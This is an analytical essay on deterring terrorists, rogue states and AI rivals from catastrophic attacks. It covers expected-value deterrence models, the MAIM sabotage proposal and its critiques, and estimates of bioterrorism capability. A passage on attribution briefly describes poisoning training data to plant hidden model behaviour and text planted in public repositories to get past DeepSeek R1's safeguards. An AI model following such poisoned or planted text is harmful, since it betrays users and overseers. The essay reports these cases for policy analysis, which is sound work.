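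A group may also fear losing the approval of its own public. Wilner reports that by 2008 al-Qaeda was spending half its airtime defending its legitimacy, after several prominent clerics and former militants condemned its methods. A Hamas leader, Abu Shannab, once said that using poison was contrary to Islamic teaching. Wilner also cites a cyanide attack in New York that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, called off. That case is less reassuring, because Zawahiri apparently thought the attack was "not sufficiently inspiring", an objection that a more spectacular weapon would have met.

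Davis and Jenkins proposed using the fear of contagion to deter terrorists. If terrorists released a disease like smallpox in the United States, travelers would carry it to the Middle East, where huge numbers of people would die. Davis and Jenkins wanted influential people in the region to discuss this openly, although their own team disagreed about the idea. An unusual advantage of this deterrent is that the disease could reach the attackers' families even if nobody found out who had released it. But it would not deter the use of a weapon that doesn't spread, or an attacker who wants everyone to die.

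Some threats are too brutal to be credible. Trager and Zagorcheva mention threatening terrorists' relatives but don't pursue the idea because it would probably win the terrorists more support. Fisher (2007) argues in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* that deterring members of terrorist networks would take a level of brutality that Americans won't accept. That may be true of fighters who expect to die, but it seems less true of a financier who fears losing his bank account.

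Even successful deterrence can be narrow and temporary. In 1996, after an Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes, Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held, but in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared, a Hezbollah raid across the border started a war. Wilner credits the damage from that war with keeping Hezbollah mostly out of the Gaza conflict of 2008 and 2009, when only about half a dozen rockets came from Lebanon. In October 2023, Hezbollah joined the fighting one day after Hamas attacked Israel.

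### When failure does not discourage an attacker

Good defenses deter people who care about success. During the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, suicide bombers at first attacked cafés, buses and markets in Israel. Israelis put guards at doors and built barriers and checkpoints, and by 2004 easy targets had become scarce. Bombers increasingly had to attack checkpoints or blow themselves up away from their targets. Wilner believes this made suicide attacks less useful and contributed to their decline. But the effect of these defenses is hard to separate from that of Israel's arrests and killings in the same years, and a bomber stopped at a checkpoint hasn't necessarily been deterred.

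Wilner also gives examples of attackers whom strong security did not deter. In 2008 gunmen attacked the American consulate in Istanbul, one of the best-protected buildings in Turkey, and three of the four died outside the entrance. Al-Qaeda has repeatedly tried to bomb airliners despite the security around them. He suggests that the publicity made these attempts worthwhile to the attackers even if they failed.

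The model needs another term for this. Let F be the value to the attacker of an attempt that fails. The expected benefit becomes

pB + (1 − p)F

The expected cost was 10 for the actor who barely minds punishment. If F is 15, the benefit is at least 15 however small the chance of success, so it always exceeds that cost. Better defenses may still stop the attack, but they won't deter the actor from trying. Aum Shinrikyo, which kept building weapons after repeated failures, may have been this kind of actor, or it may have still expected to succeed.

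If an attacker values even failed attempts, analysts also have reason to keep the attempt rate and the success rate separate. For example, screening DNA orders might make nearly every attempt to build a dangerous virus fail without changing the number of attempts. Defenders would then have to keep the screening working indefinitely.

### Threats also need a promise

A threat of punishment only works if the actor can avoid the punishment by holding back. Suppose the actor who fears punishment believes there is a 30 percent chance that its enemies will kill or imprison its members whatever it does. An attack raises that risk to 50 percent, and only the increase can deter the actor. The expected loss from attacking falls from 105 to 45, which is less than the benefit of 60, so the actor attacks.

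The United States had this problem with al-Qaeda. Davis and Jenkins observe that Washington had little to offer terrorist organizations in exchange for restraint, because they knew it was trying to eradicate them. Wilner acknowledges the difficulty and leaves it for future research. The problem is probably less serious for threats against financiers, sponsors and local groups, who can more easily believe that they will be left alone if they stay out of the fight.

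Trying to look dangerous can make the problem worse. In 1995 advisers to US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, wrote *Essentials of Post–Cold War Deterrence*, a paper on deterring countries other than the former Soviet Union from using weapons of mass destruction. The paper said that portraying American leaders as too rational and cool-headed would hurt the United States, and that adversaries should fear the country might become "irrational and vindictive if its vital interests are attacked".

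This can make sense because retaliation often harms the government that carries it out, and a rational government might decide against it. A reputation for losing control makes the threat more believable. But adversaries may also conclude that such a government could attack them for no reason. Suppose the reputation raises the chance of punishment after an attack from 50 to 60 percent, but also raises the chance of punishment without one from zero to 35 percent. Attacking then increases the chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points instead of 50, and the actor in the example attacks.

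Other governments can use the same tactic. A weak state that faces a much stronger enemy has good reason to seem reckless, so a leader's wild threats are poor evidence that he cannot be deterred. His response to a clear and serious threat is better evidence.

### How states called rogue have responded to threats

Iraq offers an unusually direct comparison. Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own people in the 1980s. In January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam in a letter not to use chemical or biological weapons and not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition, but its troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells.

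Saddam therefore disregarded one part of the warning and apparently heeded another. He may have believed that a chemical attack would end his rule and that burning oil wells would not. Other explanations include the speed of the coalition's advance, which gave Iraqi commanders little chance to use chemical weapons. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with either the idea that rogue leaders are indifferent to retaliation or the idea that a single warning will restrain them from everything.

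Trager and Zagorcheva expect this sort of pattern among states that sponsor terrorism. Such a state may get away with supporting small attacks, because powerful countries won't go to war over them. Those countries will respond much more forcefully to a large attack, so even a determined sponsor has to be careful. North Korea's behavior looks similar. It has not invaded South Korea since the Korean War ended in 1953, but it shelled a South Korean island in 2010.

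Pakistan is a more doubtful success. Pervez Musharraf, its president at the time, said an American official warned the country after the 2001 attacks to "be prepared to be bombed". Pakistan broke with the Taliban, at least officially. Wilner treats this as successful pressure, but years later American officials were still accusing Pakistani intelligence officers of helping the Taliban, which suggests that a state can publicly meet a demand while secretly evading it.

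Weapons transfers are the most relevant case for catastrophic risk. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for passing such weapons on. As far as anyone knows, no state has ever given a terrorist group a nuclear weapon. Governments have their own reasons not to hand their most powerful weapons to people they don't control, so deterrence may not be the only explanation.

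Failures of deterrence are visible, but most successes are not, because a government that a threat has restrained looks exactly like one that was never going to attack. Trager and Zagorcheva add that a quiet period may be a bad sign, because a group that fears retaliation for small attacks may be saving its strength for a large one. The record suggests only that states called rogue often respond to threats against their rulers' survival, and much less reliably to milder threats.

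### The attacker with nobody to pressure

Most of the replies to the skeptics are about organizations and barely cover a person with no sponsor, territory, followers or wish to survive. The editor's note to Becker's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* describes such attackers as having "no ranks to be penetrated" and as often being noticed only after they have struck. Threats to a political cause can't deter an attacker who doesn't have one, and the police can't step in early if nobody else knows about the plan.

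Few attackers are this isolated. According to a Lawfare article, the two San Bernardino killers were married to each other, and the man who drove a truck into a crowd in Nice had been in contact with various radicals. Islamic State leaders in Syria guided many attackers who at first seemed to be acting alone. These contacts give investigators a chance to find a plot, and some of the people involved may fear prison even if the attacker doesn't.

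Becker argues that most lone attackers pose a limited danger. One reason, according to Brookings' *Why Lone Wolves Fail*, is that they usually have no training, often fail, and kill fewer people than professional terrorists when they succeed. For mass-casualty weapons in particular, a lack of skill has stopped attackers who can't be deterred.

AI could change this by raising p and lowering K, and small changes in difficulty matter most for actors whom threats barely affect. Suppose the actor who barely minds punishment has only an 8 percent chance of success. The attack has an expected benefit of 8 and an expected cost of 10, so the actor doesn't attack. If AI assistance saves enough time and money to cut K from 5 to 2, the expected cost falls to 7 and the attack becomes worthwhile, even though it is no more likely to succeed. The same saving would hardly matter to an actor who fears punishment,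 whose expected cost would still be 102, down from 105.

### How AI may weaken attribution

In the model, q, the chance of punishment, is the chance that investigators identify the attacker multiplied by the chance that a government then acts. If each is 50 percent, q is only 25 percent. In the earlier example, the actor who fears punishment attacked when q was 25 percent.

Identifying the source of an unconventional weapon was already difficult before AI. In 2004, Libya gave the United States a sample of uranium gas from its secret nuclear program, but Wilner reported seven years later that the gas's origin was still uncertain. Investigators had the material and a cooperative government, which they could hardly count on after a surprise attack.

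AI may add to the difficulty. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that AI tools could automate the steps of a cyberattack, including evading detection, and that opaque AI systems make it harder to judge an adversary's intentions and capabilities. If an AI-controlled system does something harmful, it may be unclear whether anyone ordered it. Lonergan also notes that governments have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks.

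Tampering with an AI model could be especially hard to trace. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe how an attacker could slip harmful examples into a model's training data, leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of quite different sizes. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that helped users get around the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Pliny co-wrote an account of the operation, but a hostile intelligence service would not have disclosed its role.

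These are reasons to expect weaker attribution, but they don't show how much weaker it will be. Lonergan points out that AI can also process large volumes of intelligence and help governments draw better inferences about their adversaries, as long as the systems are reliable. AI may therefore help investigators as well as attackers.

If attacks became harder to attribute, the change would matter most for actors whom threats now restrain. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the actor who fears punishment sees its expected loss from attacking drop from 105 to 55, and it attacks. For the actor who barely minds punishment, the expected loss drops only from 10 to 7.5, and it would have attacked anyway. Groups that use violence to publicize a cause often claim responsibility, since an anonymous attack does little for them. A government that wants to do a rival serious damage without starting a war has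 the most to gain from hiding its role.

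## What deterrence between AI powers assumes about rogue actors

Weak attribution matters less if governments act before an attack instead of punishing it afterwards. MAIM, the mutual sabotage scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for rivals such as the United States and China, would work this way.

### How the threat of sabotage would work

MAIM addresses the danger that one country will build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, while its rivals have nothing comparable. If the country keeps control of it, the country might neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate those rivals. If the country loses control, the superintelligence might kill everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is complete.

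The clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

A rival would start with espionage, to learn where the project is and how far it has got. It could then sabotage the work covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data. If it escalated further, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on datacenters, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which could lead to war.

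In theory, a government that expects this escalation won't start the project, because it would spend billions on something that never works. This is mostly deterrence by denial. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the top of the escalation ladder is punishment, since attacks on other targets would hurt a country even if its AI project succeeded.

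Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, and they want to make the threats less dangerous. They propose that governments discuss in advance what they would attack, build datacenters away from cities so that strikes kill fewer people, and eventually accept inspections.

### The rational-actor condition

MAIM requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be "restricted to rational actors". Nonproliferation is therefore needed to limit what rogue actors are able to do, while deterrence restrains what powerful states intend to do. China could keep training advanced models but would have reason not to attempt a recursion, while a terrorist group should never get the chips or the most dangerous models.

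MAIM's proponents have not always separated deterring rival states from stopping rogue actors. Their TIME article for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes MAIM as a way to "restrict the ambitions of rivals and malicious actors". A threat to destroy datacenters doesn't deter a group that has none, though sabotage might hinder terrorists indirectly by delaying models that they could later steal.

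The rationality condition also doesn't separate the actors assigned to deterrence from those assigned to nonproliferation. MIRI's version requires only that an actor give some weight to costs and benefits. North Korea's rulers probably meet that standard, since they have avoided acts likely to end their rule, and so does a terrorist financier who fears losing his money. Yet both are assigned to nonproliferation. It may be right to deny them the technology, but for reasons other than irrationality.

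### Major powers can be imprudent too

Rational actors aren't necessarily careful. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that competing powers may accept a risk of at least 10 percent of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of a runaway reaction destroying the world had been above about three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

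A government could accept such a risk without misjudging it. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1,000 to an uncontrolled AI and 400 to domination by a rival, and whoever builds superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the rival races and the government holds back, the government's expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 400 = 460. If it races too, with an even chance of winning, its expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 400 = 280, so racing is the better choice. That would remain true if the catastrophe were worse, because the same 10 percent risk appears in both sums.

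*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point with a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if it retaliates, and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 0.1, each extra unit of damage raises the prize needed to justify a first strike by nine units, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AI race, the country that comes second can't retaliate, and it shares the ruin if the winner loses control, so fear of ruin deters both sides much less.

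If neither government raced, neither would lose anything. RAND warns that the United States and China could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races for fear of the other although both would be better off holding back. Being able to sabotage each other's projects might help them escape it, because holding back would no longer mean letting the rival win. The table shows the expected losses if a government can stop its rival's project 80 percent of the time.

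| The government's choice | It cannot stop the rival | It can stop the rival 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 460 | 92 |
| Race | 280 | 136 |

Holding back is now better, if we ignore the risk that sabotage starts a war. But these figures are for a government that wants only to avoid defeat. If it also valued dominance for its own sake at more than about 54, it would both race and sabotage its rival, and only a threat to its own project could stop it.

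Some people who build AI also put the risk in double digits. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. The estimate followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) lists figures attributed to Amodei (10 to 25 percent) and Elon Musk (20 percent), but cautions that such numbers express personal confidence, because there are no past cases from which to calculate odds.

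Someone who believes these figures may understand the danger and carry on anyway, possibly because they think a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, suggests a stranger reason, that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. If any would, the danger comes from an extreme goal inside a respectable company, and a threat model that includes such goals only for terrorists would omit it.

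### What sabotage can and cannot stop

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), listed seven features of nuclear deterrence in April 2025 that MAIM lacks or might lack, including reliable retaliation and clear attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage is meant to happen before the dangerous AI exists, and it can stop a project even if the owners never learn who was responsible.

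A saboteur has to find the project and be able to damage it, but doesn't need to understand or influence the people running it. Sabotage can therefore stop a rogue actor who needs a large, visible datacenter, whatever that actor's motives, but not one who runs a downloaded model on modest hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja do not draw this inference about rogue actors.

| Actor | What the actor needs | Could sabotage stop the actor? |
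|---|---|---|
| A cautious government seeking dominance | A large datacenter | Yes, and the threat alone might be enough |
| A ruler who doesn't mind dying | A large datacenter | Yes, but the threat alone might not be enough |
| A company that underestimates the danger | A large datacenter | Yes, and the threat might work if the company believed it |
| A lone attacker with an open-weight model | A few computers | No |
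| A government unit with the same model | A few computers | No |

A "yes" in the table means only that the actor has a target that can be attacked. The table also separates stopping an actor from deterring one. For example, the ruler who doesn't mind dying might ignore every warning but still lose the datacenter in an attack.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case for deterrence because their release is irreversible. Once copies are on thousands of private computers, destroying the datacenter that trained the model does not affect them. An attacker who needs much more capability than the downloaded model provides may still need a large datacenter, which can be sabotaged. Whether sabotage can stop an attacker therefore depends on how much computing power the harmful act requires, which can change as models and hardware improve.

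Even large projects may become harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could hide datacenters underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's datacenters are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that it would weaken if AI came to depend less on centralized computing, and suggested that states might agree to keep computing centralized. Such an agreement might work between two superpowers, but an extremist with a home computer would not join it.

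Private companies also complicate deterrence. In a Modern War Institute essay researched at RAND, Iskander Rehman notes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project worked in isolation under state control. Companies now lead AI development, and some publish their models. A government could restrain itself in response to a foreign threat and still fail to restrain a company on its territory.

### Would a determined state give in?

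Rehman and two RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised an objection to MAIM in 2025. They argued that a country that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid being sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend money protecting its datacenters, which would leave less for research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it refused all negotiation and fortified its project, its rivals would at least learn that it was seeking dominance.

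These effects might slow a state without deterring it. MIRI argues that the threat of delay is too weak to deter a country that believes it is competing for permanent security or world domination. Under the deterrence formula, if a state valued success at 10,000 and the losses from trying at 100, sabotage would have to push its chance of success below 1 percent to deter it.

Sabotage doesn't have a very good record. Abecassis mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis observed, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. Few people have run such exercises, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the view that sabotage mostly just delays projects.

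Fear and ambition could also lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse. MIRI notes that uncertainty might have the opposite effect, because cautious leaders may avoid a gamble even when the average outcome looks good. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nuclear deterrence survived even though its assumptions, including rationality, were often under strain. This suggests that deterrence doesn't require perfect rationality, but it doesn't show that an AI race would leave as much room for error.

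### Could rivals recognize the danger in time?

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, the automation of AI research happens gradually. Both MIRI and the IAPS critics worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. These are easier to monitor, but restricting them would also delay some of AI's benefits.

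Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work even when the threshold is vague. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This may be because vague threats work, or only because nobody capable of such an attack wanted to make one.

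A clear line is of little use if states can't tell when a rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible errors. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, which could lead to a needless attack. Or they might miss a real breakthrough because it came from a better algorithm rather than more chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

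Rehman compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which British and American weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some American officials didn't want to believe the evidence. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave similar evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They add that poor information would make an AI race dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true but only a partial answer, because a system for calming the race has to work with the information governments will have. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers this circular because a state would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections, and would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

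In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney estimated a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but Delaney co-wrote the IAPS critique and still thinks MAIM has a real chance of emerging.

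### The turn toward resilience in 2026

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that don't rely on sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and repeats the 2025 warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expects that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and therefore that no single moment would justify a war. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium plan, the United States and China would watch each other closely, protect their societies against AI-enabled harm, and promise not to attack each other's AI.

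In April, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommended resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American technological progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the fears behind the race, particularly that a country with powerful AI would use it to threaten other countries' survival.

Rogue actors matter more in Mazarr's proposal than in MAIM. Mazarr anticipates separate incidents, such as an attempt to make a lethal pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, few of which would come from great powers. Better defenses would help against all of these, including attacks by people with downloaded models. But Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure. If other countries did the same, sabotage would become less effective against a reckless project that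 needed a large datacenter.

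## Why capability defines the category better than actor type

Whether sabotage can stop a dangerous project depends mostly on the equipment the project needs, and hardly at all on whether its owner is a terrorist, a pariah state or a respectable company. Other controls work in a similar way. Screening DNA orders hampers anyone who has to buy DNA, whatever their reasons for wanting it. This suggests defining the category by what actors can do. The argument has five premises:

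1. Outsiders can rarely observe an actor's motives, and have trouble changing them.
2. Labels such as "terrorist" and "rogue state" leave out some very dangerous actors.
3. The same labels take in groups that can do little harm.
4. A single label can cover actors whose abilities differ enormously.
5. Evaluators can test a capability, but they can't test a label.

No one author makes the whole argument, and some of the writers who supply parts of it would probably reject the conclusion.

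### Motives are hard to observe and change

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the risk that someone acting alone, or in a group of up to five, will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Public records were a poor guide to how many people would try. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. But some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend to use ricin, over 30 times as many. The records may miss plots that police stopped without publicizing them and plots that people abandoned.

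Righetti's estimates of willingness are even less precise than the estimates of ability. The 90 percent range for how many laboratory biologists with PhDs would try in a given year is 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. The range for how many people could make such a virus without being stopped is 23,000 to 405,000, a factor of about 18. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow the range for willingness. The premise holds only in the modest form that motives are harder to measure than abilities.

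Motives also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, and compares it to the richest 1 percent, whose membership changes every year. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a young astrophysicist, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Anyone listing dangerous people when she was a student would have had no reason to include her.

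Ćirković uses the story to support the case for deradicalization, and adds that heavy surveillance could itself radicalize more people. A novel is weak evidence for how common such radicalization is. The story can also illustrate a point Ćirković doesn't make, that Ye's hatred endangers humanity only because the military gives her access to a powerful transmitter.

### Dangerous actors whom the labels miss

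In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) pointed out that people usually discuss bioweapons as something terrorists might build with a freely available AI model, although state militaries probably build most of the worst ones. Existing definitions of "rogue actor" exclude some or all of these militaries. Some cover only non-state actors. Hendrycks and colleagues include small pariah states, but their definition would still exclude the Soviet Union, which spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons.

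Ngo argues that the best policy can reverse depending on which actors are the main danger. If they are terrorists, there is a case for keeping powerful models off the internet. If they are states, open models may be better, because states will have AI for offense anyway and everyone else could use the open models for defense.

Being able to build the worst weapons doesn't make a state the actor most likely to release them, and some evidence counts against putting states first. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how Soviet scientists made germs more virulent and harder to treat and diagnose, but finds no evidence that any state program directly tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. States have used milder biological weapons, and Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War.

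The most likely attacker also depends on how hard the weapon is to make. *Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a chain of independent steps, with a few powerful actors and many weak ones. If there are many steps, the attacker is probably powerful, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. Suppose one state has a 90 percent chance of completing each step, 10,000 amateurs have a 10 percent chance each, and all of them try once. With five steps, the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.59 from the state and 0.1 from the amateurs, but with four steps it is about 0.66 from the state and 1 from the amateurs.

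| Steps needed | Expected successes by the state | Expected successes by the amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10 |

An analyst who assumed that the threat came from "states" or "terrorists" would be wrong in half of these rows. If AI removes steps, the source of the threat can change even if the actors stay the same.

Defining rogue actors by type can also miss insiders. The FBI suspects that Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist who worked on anthrax, mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. Before the attacks he was a respected researcher, and looking for terrorists or rogue states would not have drawn attention to him. A list of people able to work with anthrax would have included him, but also all of his colleagues.

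### Groups that can do little harm

In the 1970s, a Chicago group called RISE wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*. The group never came close to succeeding. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) find this typical of violent non-state actors who have wanted to do existential harm, and write that these actors' ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability".

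A definition based on what actors want can also include people who threaten nobody. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* has a category for those who are willing to end the world but lack the technology, and its two examples are Islamic State and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT). VHEMT wants humanity to die out voluntarily, by people choosing not to have children, so its members would have no obvious reason to use a plague.

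A group that is harmless today may not stay harmless, so it makes sense to keep watching groups like RISE for changes in what they can do.

### A lone attacker and North Korea

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, within minutes. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). It attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation that it also blames for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

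The thieves had evidently planned the laundering in advance. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 digital wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision, not the work of an AI agent. Investigators and companies froze about $3 billion. Suspected North Korean hackers have caused more than $13 billion in such losses since 2021.

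Many writers would call both North Korea and a lone attacker with a kitchen laboratory "rogue actors". Righetti assumes that lone attackers have between $10,000 and $1 million to spend. The unfrozen part of the Binance haul was worth more than 3,000 times the upper figure, although launderers will take a share. The motive was ordinary. According to Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, American authorities say such thefts are meant to bring in revenue for an isolated regime and that the money helps to pay for weapons.

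More specific labels have the same problem. Among state biological weapons programs, South Africa's cost an estimated $30 million, Iraq's $80 million, and the Soviet Union's more than 1,000 times as much as South Africa's. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, which is more than South Africa's program cost and less than Iraq's. Aum's figure also covers chemical weapons, and its biological program failed, so spending is only a rough measure of ability, though a better one than the label "state".

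### Evaluators can test a capability

An evaluator can test whether an AI model makes people more capable by giving volunteers a laboratory task, letting half of them use the model, and comparing how many in each half succeed. No experiment can settle whether someone is a "rogue actor", because people who use the term disagree about what it means.

Righetti proposes thresholds that a trial could check. One is whether AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. An analyst could put that result into a risk model, and another could repeat the trial and might get a different answer.

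This premise is stronger for AI models and volunteers than for actual adversaries. Researchers can't enroll a North Korean military unit in a trial, and governments hide their abilities as well as their intentions. Analysts therefore have to infer an adversary's capability from its past actions. Thefts like the one from Binance show what North Korean hackers can do to a well-funded company, but they provide little evidence of what the country's biologists can do.

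### How the number of capable people affects the risk

Suppose one person in ten million is willing to start a pandemic, and willingness is unrelated to ability. If 30,000 people have the ability, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.003. If 30 million people have it, the expected number is 3. The chance that at least one such person exists rises from 0.3 percent to 95 percent, even though nobody's motives have changed.

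These figures are hypothetical, but the smaller group has a real counterpart. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch, but that nobody currently knows of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released. GCSP's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to cause new pandemics single-handedly. The larger group is an extreme case. Righetti counts only about 20 million people with relevant STEM degrees, so 30 million would require tools that made the work easy for nearly all of them and for many others.

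Bostrom reasons the same way about the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the people a technology has made capable of mass destruction.

Willingness would have to fall to one in ten billion, less than one person on Earth, to offset a thousandfold increase in capable people. No deradicalization program could plausibly achieve that. But a thousandfold increase in willingness would be just as bad, because the two factors are multiplied. Capability deserves more attention only if it is more likely to change by a large factor. That seems to be the case with AI, which could spread rare skills quickly, though Bostrom suggests that one successful attack might give other people the idea.

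### When ability and willingness are related

The assumption that willingness is unrelated to ability is probably wrong. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says listeners may doubt that someone who wants to bring down civilization would also have the skills. Years of training might put off people who are angry or disturbed. If the 30,000 capable people were only a tenth as likely as others to be willing, the expected number of attackers would fall from 0.003 to 0.0003.

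Righetti assumes instead that specialists are more likely to attempt a biological attack, because they are more likely to know that one is possible and people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. A project that takes a year and has a 1 percent chance of success is less tempting than one that takes three months and has a 20 percent chance. Righetti therefore assumes that 0.3 per million laboratory biologists with PhDs would try each year, compared with 0.03 per million people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 0.01 per million others.

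Righetti then considers a future AI that can teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, assuming no further safeguards. In that scenario, the rate of attempts doubles for everyone except the PhDs, presumably because success has become more feasible. The figures in the table are products of Righetti's central estimates.

| Group | Capable people now | Expected attempts per year now | Capable people with AI | Expected attempts per year with AI |
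|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 20,000 | 0.006 | 40,000 | 0.012 |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | 66,000 | 0.002 | 726,000 | 0.044 |
| Others | 66,000 | 0.001 | 660,000 | 0.013 |
| Total | 152,000 | 0.009 | 1,426,000 | 0.069 |

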